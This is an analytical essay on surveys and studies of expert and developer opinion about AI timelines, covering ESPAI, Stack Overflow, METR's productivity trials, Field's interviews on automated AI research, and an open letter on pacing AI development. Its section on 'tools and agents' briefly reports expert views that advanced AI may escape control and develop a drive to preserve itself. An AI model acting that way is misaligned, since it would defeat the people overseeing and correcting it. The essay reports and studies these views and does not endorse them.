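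His most useful change is to show how much respondents disagree. The narrow band around the average curve in the published graphs shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. The band shrinks as more people reply, however much they disagree. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, many people gave answers close to 0% and many others close to 100%, so an average near the middle would match hardly anyone's answer.

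Adamczewski recommends against reducing the survey to the single year in which the chance reaches 50%. His preferred summary is that experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. He admits that even "the median expert thinks" simplifies too much, since no respondent was asked about either year. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) raises the same concern about turning survey answers into probabilities for a later expert panel.

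## Surveys of working developers, and a test of their judgement

The ESPAI answers come from people who publish papers. Companies, magazines and newsletters survey working developers, sometimes tens of thousands at once. They ask developers which AI tools they use, whether they trust those tools and whether they fear for their jobs, but they do not seem to ask when AGI will arrive.

### Finding engineers to ask

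ESPAI's organisers could write to authors because conferences publish their names. No such list exists for engineers, since most publish nothing and their code usually sits on an employer's private servers. Job titles don't reliably identify them either. A "data scientist" may train models at one firm and draw sales charts at another, and many people who write code all day have titles that don't mention software.

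The definition of a professional developer can change even within one survey. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known annual survey of developers. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents could describe themselves as developers by profession until 2025, but the 2026 questionnaire dropped that question. Our World in Data now counts people who say that creating code is a primary part of their job, who may not be the same group.

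Organisers therefore start from whatever list or audience they can reach.

| Sampling frame | Main strength | Whom it favours | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a question site | Very large samples | Frequent visitors | People who ask a chatbot instead |
| Contributors to public code | Organisers can see recent work | Open-source enthusiasts | Engineers whose code is private |
| Members of professional bodies | A known total, so a true response rate | Probably academics and older engineers | Programmers who never join |
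| Company payrolls | Every employee is on the list | Staff of firms that agree to take part | Freelancers |
| Newsletter readers | Cheap and quick | People who follow their industry closely | Everyone else |

Stack Overflow recruits mainly through messages on its own site, blog posts, emails, banner adverts and social media, so its most engaged users are the most likely to take part, as Stack Overflow (2025) acknowledges. AI is also drawing users away from the site. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 64% visit less often for simple questions. Responses fell from more than 65,000 in 2024 (*Where developers feel AI coding tools are working*, Stack Overflow, 2024) to 49,009 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. Developers who have replaced the site with a chatbot are probably keener on AI than average, and they are among the most likely to miss the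 invitation.

The survey software also blocks several countries, including Iran and Cuba, and Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) warned that some users in China might have trouble with it. Missing Chinese developers could greatly affect the results of a question about AGI, because ESPAI respondents who had studied in China expected HLMI much sooner than other respondents did.

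Few engineers reply when researchers write to them directly. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, looked for technical workers on GitHub, in university directories, on X and among its staff's contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed took part, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023.

A payroll is the only one of these sampling frames that includes engineers who never post questions, share code or read newsletters. But it covers only one employer, and staff may be reluctant to tell a company that sells AI that its product wastes their time. Existing staff polls are also small. METR counts fewer than 20 respondents in the surveys that Anthropic published with two of its Claude models, and 130 in a poll for a third.

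Newsletter surveys reach a narrower group. More than 3,000 readers answered *The Pragmatic Engineer 2025 Survey* (Gergely, 2025). The newsletter covers big technology companies and startups from the viewpoint of senior engineers, and many subscribers charge it to a training budget, so a lone programmer at a small manufacturer is unlikely to subscribe.

The subject of a survey can skew the sample as well. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* quotes the organisers of a 2026 survey of 7,258 developers, who warn that a questionnaire about AI probably attracts people who already use AI and care about it. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, tries to correct its sample afterwards. For its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025), it used 34 criteria to discard suspicious responses, such as forms filled in too fast, and weighted the 24,534 that remained. Weighting can correct a country's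 share of the replies, but it can't correct an excess of JetBrains customers unless someone knows how common they are among all developers.

### Use, trust and jobs

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI in its surveys rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. But more respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI output (46%) than trusted it (33%), and two-thirds had run into answers that were almost right, but not quite (Stack Overflow, 2025).

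In 2025, 41% of professional developers surveyed rated AI tools bad or very poor at complex tasks, and 29% rated them good or very good. Stack Overflow's commentary gives 29% as the share who thought the tools struggled, which looks like a mix-up of the two figures. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) also reports that 64% of respondents didn't see AI as a threat to their jobs, down from 68% the year before.

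Most of the increase in trust between the 2025 and 2026 surveys probably comes from a change in the question. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 87% of respondents have some level of trust in AI output, and calls this a huge increase from 31%. In 2025 people chose between degrees of trust and distrust. In 2026 four of the six options began with "I trust it" and added a condition. The most popular, at 48%, was trusting AI when the output is easy to verify, which a developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose without changing their mind. Only 7% trusted AI for many tasks that included important decisions.

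The question about general attitude changed less, and its answers also shifted less. The share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools rose from 60% to 62%, although the "very favourable" share within those totals rose from 23% to 32%. So developers probably did warm to AI, but much less than the trust figures suggest. Fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents answered either question, and the questionnaire had grown from 62 questions to 103.

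The 2026 sample also had a larger share of people who worked alone, mostly freelancers, up from 4% to over 10%. Wired's survey the year before had found that freelance coders seemed to like AI more than full-time ones, so the change in respondents could explain some of the new warmth towards AI.

Wired surveyed 730 coders and developers with varied experience and employers and published the results in March 2025, according to Conffab's *How Software Engineers Actually Use AI* (2025). beSpacific's article of the same title describes a split between programmers who used AI routinely and others who firmly opposed it. The sceptics compared it to an overly efficient intern. Most respondents did not expect AI to take their jobs, according to a summary on Fast Feed. Wired also gave the data to ChatGPT and asked for a conclusion, and its conclusion matched theirs.

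Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), an online survey of 5,463 developers, found that about half the respondents had a positive overall opinion of AI and about four in ten a negative one. In Stack Overflow's survey, which ran during the same summer, only 22% had an unfavourable view of using AI tools at work. The two samples differ, but a developer can easily like using a coding agent and still have a negative opinion of AI overall.

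Other questionnaires cover the tools in more detail. DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025), from a research programme on software delivery, includes a question on how many AI models people use at work. Gergely and Elin, who run The Pragmatic Engineer's 2026 survey, ask which tools have stayed in use. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities asked 1,963 Americans with programming backgrounds how much they used language models in their work.

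None of these surveys appears to have asked for the date of AGI, or for the probability that it arrives by some year. A few questions come close:

| Survey | Replies | Closest question to an AGI forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 49,009 | If AI can do most coding tasks, when would you still ask a person for help? | 4% thought they would no longer need people |
| Wired, 2025 | 730 | Will AI take coders' jobs? | Most thought not |
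| Devographics, 2026 | 5,463 | How likely is a forced change of career within five years? | 26% thought it somewhat or very likely |
| METR, 2026 | 349 | How much will AI multiply the value of your work in March 2027? | Median 2.5 times |

Stack Overflow assumed in its question that AI can do most coding and did not ask when that would happen. The Devographics question has a deadline, but it covers any reason beyond the respondent's control, so someone who expects a recession could give the same answer as someone who expects AGI. Of the four, only METR asked for a forecast about AI with a date, and just 87 of its 349 respondents were software engineers.

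The main gap in the evidence about engineers is that the questionnaire tens of thousands of them fill in every summer doesn't ask when they expect AGI. One extra question would produce more forecasts from practising engineers than anyone has ever collected. A much smaller survey by Severin Field in 2025 did ask engineers, as well as academics, about advanced AI. Engineers' essays are also mostly about how useful AI is, so the survey organisers may be asking about what their readers argue over.

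### The METR trial

Engineers' forecasts might be worth having because engineers use the tools every day. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in 2025, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Perhaps daily users know the tools better, or perhaps people who trust a tool use it more. The most experienced developers, however, were the most distrustful. An opinion survey can't show who is right, because it doesn't measure what the tools achieved.

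Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made such a measurement in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew well. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. On 136 tasks, developers could use any AI tools they liked, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time. On the other 110, they could use none. Tasks took about two hours on average.

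The researchers estimated the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

after adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. A negative result means that AI saved time. They also asked outside experts to predict the result, gave them details of the design, and paid them according to how close they came.

| Who estimated it | Change in time | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
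|---|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics, in advance | −39% | 37 minutes |
| 54 experts in machine learning, in advance | −38% | 37 minutes |
| The 16 developers, in advance | −24% | 46 minutes |
| The 16 developers, afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers thought AI had cut the time their work took by a fifth, when it had increased it by about that much. Because the study had so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's 95% range runs from 2% to 39%. But even at the low end, their estimate was off by more than 20 percentage points.

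Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the projects' size and the developers' familiarity with them, which left less for AI to add. They say AI may well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

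The developers probably misjudged AI's effect on their speed partly because they did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long the same task took with and without AI. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster. They could still tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

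The trial depended on self-report, since the developers logged their own hours, though for some tasks the researchers could compare those hours with the recordings. This matters for survey design because people can report fairly well what they did and how long it took, but are unreliable about what would have happened without AI, which a question about productivity asks them to estimate.

### Why the follow-up failed

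METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both ranges include no effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

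The problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so it saves 30% overall. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the experiment, it measures a saving of only 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also thinks developers were likely getting a larger speed-up from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier.

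A participant in the first trial had seen the same problem there. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, the developer describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and says that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. A reanalysis of the later data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), looks for differences between tasks and developers that might explain METR's modest overall estimate of a 6% speed-up. It reaches an estimate of about 20% by deliberately favouring tasks and developers with large gains, but presents this as a way to explore the effect of selection, not as a best guess.

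Timing had become harder too. Developers who run several agents often do something else while they wait, so it is unclear how long a single task took. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop people holding back particular tasks, but would probably drive away even more developers who refuse to work without AI.

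While the experiment was having problems, METR returned to surveys. In its survey of early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, which leaves out tasks they did only because AI made them quick, respondents gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. They put the gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the trial was measuring a slowdown then. The survey and the trial covered different people and different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. However, METR was able to examine the public output of two people who claimed enormous gains, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

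METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious.

### What a slowdown says about forecasting

The trial is a good reason to distrust developers' estimates of their own speed-up, but it does not show who forecasts AGI best. Estimating how much time a tool saved last month is a different skill from predicting what machines will be able to do in 20 years, and the trial tested only the first. Its 16 developers were also not especially practised with AI. Nearly all had used a chatbot before, but only 44% had used Cursor.

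The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were off by 57 percentage points, compared with 43 for the developers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the developers were predicting the effect on their own work and the experts were predicting the effect on other people's. But if the trial is a reason to ignore engineers' views on AGI, it is at least as strong a reason to ignore the views of the researchers who usually answer the surveys.

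A mistake about the present can lead to a better forecast. A developer who wrongly believed in early 2025 that AI was already saving 20% of their time, and expected no further progress, would have forecast about the right figure for the returning developers in the second experiment, if METR's shaky estimate of 18% is correct. A colleague who correctly noticed the slowdown and expected it to last would have been much further off. Forecasting AGI depends mostly on judging the rate of improvement, and a trial of one generation of tools can't test that judgement.

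### A survey that would fill the gap

The cheapest improvement would be for Stack Overflow to add a question about AGI to its next survey. That would produce many answers, but from an unknown part of the profession. A survey that could support a claim about engineers in general needs a better sampling frame, probably one based on payrolls. An independent organiser could draw employers at random from business registers, with separate draws for AI companies, other software firms, and organisations such as banks and hospitals. Each employer would then pick engineers at random from its payroll and would never see their answers.

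Freelancers need to be recruited separately, perhaps through GitHub. It would also be worth asking a sample of Stack Overflow users the same questions. If all three sources gave similar dates, the choice of source would matter less than it seems to, and later surveys could use the cheapest one.

The organisers should determine eligibility by asking about recent work rather than job titles, such as whether someone has built or run software for pay in the past three months. They should report results separately for people who train models, people who build products on top of models, people who use AI to write other software, and people who keep systems running. A single average would hide any differences between these groups. Published researchers should get the same questions in the same weeks, because a shift in opinion over even a few months could be mistaken for a difference between professions.

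About 400 replies per group would give a margin of sampling error of roughly five percentage points either way. Four groups of engineers would need 1,600 replies, which means 80,000 invitations at METR's 2% response rate or about 10,700 at ESPAI's 15%. Even with 80,000 invitations, the views of the other 98% would remain unknown, so the money is better spent on inviting fewer people and persuading more of them to reply. Paying $50 per reply would cost $80,000, and the organisers should reserve some money to follow up with a random sample of those who ignore the first invitation. A short form would also help. Many of METR's participants complained of fatigue, and many people would quit before reaching an AGI question near the end of a list of 103.

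The main question should use ESPAI's definition of HLMI, despite its faults, because this allows a comparison with four earlier rounds. Half the respondents should name years and half should give probabilities, as in ESPAI, and everyone should be able to answer "never". A separate question should cover whether current methods are enough. Another could cover a target that engineers know at first hand, such as an AI system that could replace a typical member of their own team for a month without help.

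None of those answers can be checked soon, so the survey also needs questions that can be settled within a year. Respondents could give the probability that at least 40% of AI users in Stack Overflow's next survey will use AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, up from 20% in 2026. They could also estimate the chance that Claude Code's share of code changes on GitHub, which METR put at about 4% in February 2026, will pass some threshold by a set date. The survey would have to specify the counting method beforehand, given how the trust question changed.

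A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Suppose an engineer gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and the first and third happen. The score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 3, or about 0.10. Someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25.

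Answers to three questions would show very little about a person's judgement, and even 30 could mislead if they all depend on the same thing. In a year of rapid progress, most of the events would happen, and optimists would score well whether or not they had good judgement. The organisers would need to run several rounds with the same people and include some questions on which enthusiasts tend to be too hopeful, such as how quickly cautious industries adopt the tools. They could then see whether the engineers with the best scores give earlier or later dates for HLMI than their colleagues, and whether engineers as a group score better than researchers.

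## Two studies comparing engineers, academics and staff of leading AI companies

Nobody has yet run a survey like that. The closest attempts are two small studies led by Severin Field, who wanted to know why AI experts disagree so sharply. One was a questionnaire meant to compare safety researchers, academics and AI engineers, and the other was a set of interviews at leading AI companies and universities. Both are informative about academics and company researchers but contain very little about engineers.

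### Field's questionnaire

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports emailing 1,090 people and receiving 111 replies, about 10%. To qualify, people needed at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role, or one peer-reviewed paper. Most were NeurIPS authors, so they came from much the same population as ESPAI's respondents. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge, who supplied most of the safety researchers.

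The responses don't distinguish engineers from researchers, because one of the options for occupation was "industry engineer or researcher". Someone who keeps a company's models running ticked the same box as a company scientist who publishes papers.

Even this combined group was small. Field gives its size as 18, but the published percentages fit 14. The industry group's answers on when AGI should be built split 36%, 29%, 29% and 7%, which is 5, 4, 4 and 1 out of 14. The figure of 18 seems to come from applying the industry share to all 111 respondents, including those who dropped out before giving an occupation. The same correction gives 57 academics, not 73.

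Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows average agreement with five of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

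| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

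The safety researchers' answers differ from those of the other two groups on every line of the table, while the academics and the industry group differ by at most 0.41 points. With so few industry answers, only a gap of at least 0.6 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The survey therefore found no clear difference between academics and industry, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

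The chart labelled "desired AGI timelines" shows when respondents thought AGI *should* be built, not when they expected it, and none of the questions asked for a forecast. Five of the 14 industry respondents (36%) wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible, compared with 13 of the 57 academics (23%). One changed answer would move the industry figure by seven percentage points, and sampling error alone leaves it with a range of roughly 16% to 61%.

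The statement about AGI being too far away comes closest to a question about timing, and 42% of all respondents agreed with it. But their answers also depend on what they think deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI in 2045 could reasonably agree or disagree.

### Tools and agents

Field describes two outlooks among the respondents. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that someone can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

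These beliefs tend to go together, but many individuals mix them. They also concern danger more than timing, although the two are connected. Respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were more likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of 0.33) and less likely to think existing methods could produce AGI (−0.31), but correlations of this size allow many exceptions.

Field was struck by how few experts knew the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.

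People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some skepticism about safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The same pattern would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to read the literature. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This result doesn't support the theory, though five minutes of reading is a weak test of it.

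### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger published the second study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, in March 2026. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Nobody in the list of participants is described as an engineer, and most of those outside universities were research scientists.

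The interviewers found seven participants through papers that turned up in searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI will design better AI in an accelerating loop. They found eight more through conference workshops on related subjects and ten through personal networks. They also asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, but a researcher who had never thought about the subject was still unlikely to be invited. The interviews are therefore a poor basis for estimating what percentage of researchers hold a view, though they are useful for learning the reasons behind it.

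Seventeen participants described roughly the same path to automated AI research:

1. AI tools speed up researchers' work, mainly by writing code, but people still direct and check everything.
2. AI systems handle parts of a research project on their own while people choose the direction.
3. AI systems run the whole cycle, from the idea to the experiment to the next idea, and human involvement slows them down.

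The first two stages are not clearly separated. The paper illustrates each with a remark by the same company researcher, who in one expected a tool that would multiply coding speed by five and in the other a tool that would multiply it by three to five.

Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out experiments from choosing which ones are worth doing, and often expected choosing to be harder for AI. A doctoral student pointed out that nobody can reliably tell in advance which idea will change a field. Two participants said the hard part is checking ideas, since a model can already produce any number of them.

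Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, yet 16 expressed some skepticism about explosive growth. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Field wrote in a later article that the interviewees did not disagree about whether this was possible, but those two did.

### Why company researchers and academics disagree

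The company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher thought people were wrong to expect a sudden event. The groups are small, Field interpreted the transcripts alone, and the AI model Claude sorted participants into the categories used in the charts, but participants described the same divide.

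Different definitions explain only a little of the disagreement, because the interviewers gave participants a common starting point by defining the main terms when they first came up. The study's definition of an explosion probably does explain how someone can fear automated research and still doubt an explosion, since it required exponential growth that eventually needed no people. But company researchers and academics also disagreed about whether there were major obstacles to automating research at all, which doesn't depend on how an explosion is defined.

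Company staff tend to prefer inside knowledge as the explanation. One former employee said that people inside had watched a series of objections turn out to be false. Staff also see models before release. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck and Anders, compares this inside information to seeing into the future. Buck, a safety researcher outside the companies, guesses that a job at one is as informative as seeing about two and a half months ahead. The company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median.

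OpenAI once kept secret an important advance, the reasoning model o1, for about ten months. But ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it, and companies now release models sooner after training. The estimate is a guess about information useful for safety, which may differ from information useful for forecasting. Even if the true figure were six months, it would hardly explain why one researcher expects automated research within a few years and another thinks it needs a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet.

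Experience with the technology may help forecasters more than inside information does. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. Working close to the technology thus seems to help with short-range forecasts, but academics in machine learning also work close to it.

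Company staff also have money at stake. Their employers need investors, and some participants said this encourages exaggeration. The interviews were anonymous, so nobody could raise funds or win promotion by sounding confident. But anonymity does not stop people from believing what suits them, and the study does not report who held shares. Academics have their own pressures. One participant said that people who raise these scenarios at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned the fear of losing funding.

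The remaining explanation, which participants also raised, is self-selection, in which people who believe in the technology leave universities to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found a similar pattern in older published predictions, where researchers working on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. The comparison rests on a few dozen statements, and AI Impacts concedes that greater expertise could produce the same gap.

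A better test, which nobody has done, would be to ask the same researchers for a forecast before they join a company and again two years later. If selection is the cause, they should already expect AGI early before they join, whereas inside knowledge or money should change their forecasts afterwards. The four former company researchers had mixed views of the path to AGI, but this fits almost any explanation, because they may have lost access to inside knowledge, lost a financial incentive, or left because they had doubts.

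Selection, reinforced by like-minded colleagues, looks like a stronger explanation than secret information, though this design can't separate the effect of selection from that of financial interest. Forecasting specialists seem closer to the academics. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they gave an 18% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, even supposing that it already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Given how the superforecasters did in Steinhardt's experiment, that figure may be too low.

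ESPAI respondents educated in China gave early dates for HLMI, but a professor from China told the interviewers that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted useful products. One professor's impression is weak evidence against a survey, and HLMI does not require an intelligence explosion. Still, it suggests that people can expect human-level machines early without sharing Silicon Valley's expectations about what happens next.

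### Milestones by August 2026

The interviewers asked participants what evidence would change their minds. This produced claims that others can check, which are rare in this literature. Several participants mentioned METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. One company researcher assumed that the horizon would double about every four months and thought it would reach 40 hours after five more doublings. Five doublings at that rate, counted from the interviews, would take until the spring of 2027.

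Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reviewed the milestones in August, about a year after the interviews. Some of them had been passed, Field wrote, and gave three examples:

| Achievement | How much it adds |
|---|---|
| Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched the best people at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Little as a prediction, because a participant already cited olympiad results during the interviews |
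| The company Sakana released an "AI Scientist" that has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers | Some, although workshops usually have a lower bar than main conferences |
| Karpathy built an agent that edits training code, trains a model, and keeps or discards the change | More, because it runs a small version of the full research cycle |

Field's list leaves out more demanding milestones. One, named by the doctoral student who doubted AI's ability to judge ideas, is an AI system that proposes a new way to refine models after their initial training and shows that it works on a large model. Field also noted that Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI, but that this probably did not make them eight times as productive. On this account, AI research in August 2026 was still mostly in the first of the three stages, with early examples of the second.

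The examples do not settle the argument between the two groups. Academics doubted that steady improvement would lead to original ideas, and neither winning an olympiad medal nor having an agent try many small changes requires the kind of originality they meant.

### A poll of safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled its upcoming attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related work. They published answers from the 59 who agreed to publication. They defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, emphasising feasibility rather than adoption. The median respondent gave an even chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

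The latest date anyone gave for an even chance was 2045, two years before the combined ESPAI forecast for HLMI. The summit's definition was easier to meet and its poll came more than two years later, so the results should differ somewhat. But in a group of 59 published AI researchers, one would expect at least a few to answer 2070 or "never", and none of the summit's respondents did.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended essays by prominent members of the same circle, polled everyone, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that it was fair for an event about existential risk to attract people worried about it. They also thought many attendees had answered before reading the essays, and they had warned in their report that the sample was self-selected.

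The reply deals reasonably well with the essays but doesn't resolve the problem with the invitations. Another reader pointed out that this problem affects the predicted dates as well as the risk estimates. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career on its dangers, and so is unlikely to become a safety leader. Inviting a wider range of safety leaders would still leave such people out. The poll is a fair record of what this community expected in early 2026, but it can't show whether the community is right.

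### Why signatures are not a sample

Selection works differently in an open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. One version listed 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, but the number kept changing, and Willison gives 1,324. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development if a slowdown became necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

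Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the head of a watchdog group who saw "such strong consensus" in the letter. The signatures can't establish a consensus because a letter, unlike a survey, doesn't record people who disagree or don't know. Someone who didn't sign may have opposed the letter, never seen it or feared the consequences of signing.

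*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the staff numbers on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

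If everyone who signed agreed with the letter, between 4.2% and 100% of these employees supported it. The table doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were five times as worried as Google's, because signing meant agreeing with the chief executive at some companies and contradicting him at others. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter and the company endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an opposing text the same day.

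The text was also broad enough that people could sign it for different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter states that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", but it gives no date and contains no forecast by its signatories.

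The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include practising engineers, but nobody can count them. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list when it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Many of those at Google and Meta call themselves software engineers, research engineers or production engineers. At Anthropic and OpenAI the usual title is "member of technical staff", which covers both engineers and researchers, and many people gave no title. The list also includes a recruiter, a content producer and a labour economist.

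The letter is good evidence that over a thousand people inside these companies, including engineers, were willing to support preparations for slowing down the work they are paid to do. One of them, Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, commented that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock". His surprise suggests that working at a leading company doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

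Field has proposed that the US government regularly interview researchers at the leading companies anonymously, to learn what they themselves expect rather than what their employers announce. If the interviewers chose people at random from staff lists, and included engineers as well as researchers, they would also hear from people who would never sign an open letter.

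## A panel of experts, forecasters and the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) goes part of the way towards regular interviews of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched it in June 2025. About once a month, the institute sends five or six questions to a panel of computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, and puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the design and the first three waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and plan to continue the panel for at least three years.

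Unlike ESPAI's recent rounds, LEAP can compare each person's new answer with the old one. Its weakness is that people drop out. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by 4% between the second and third.

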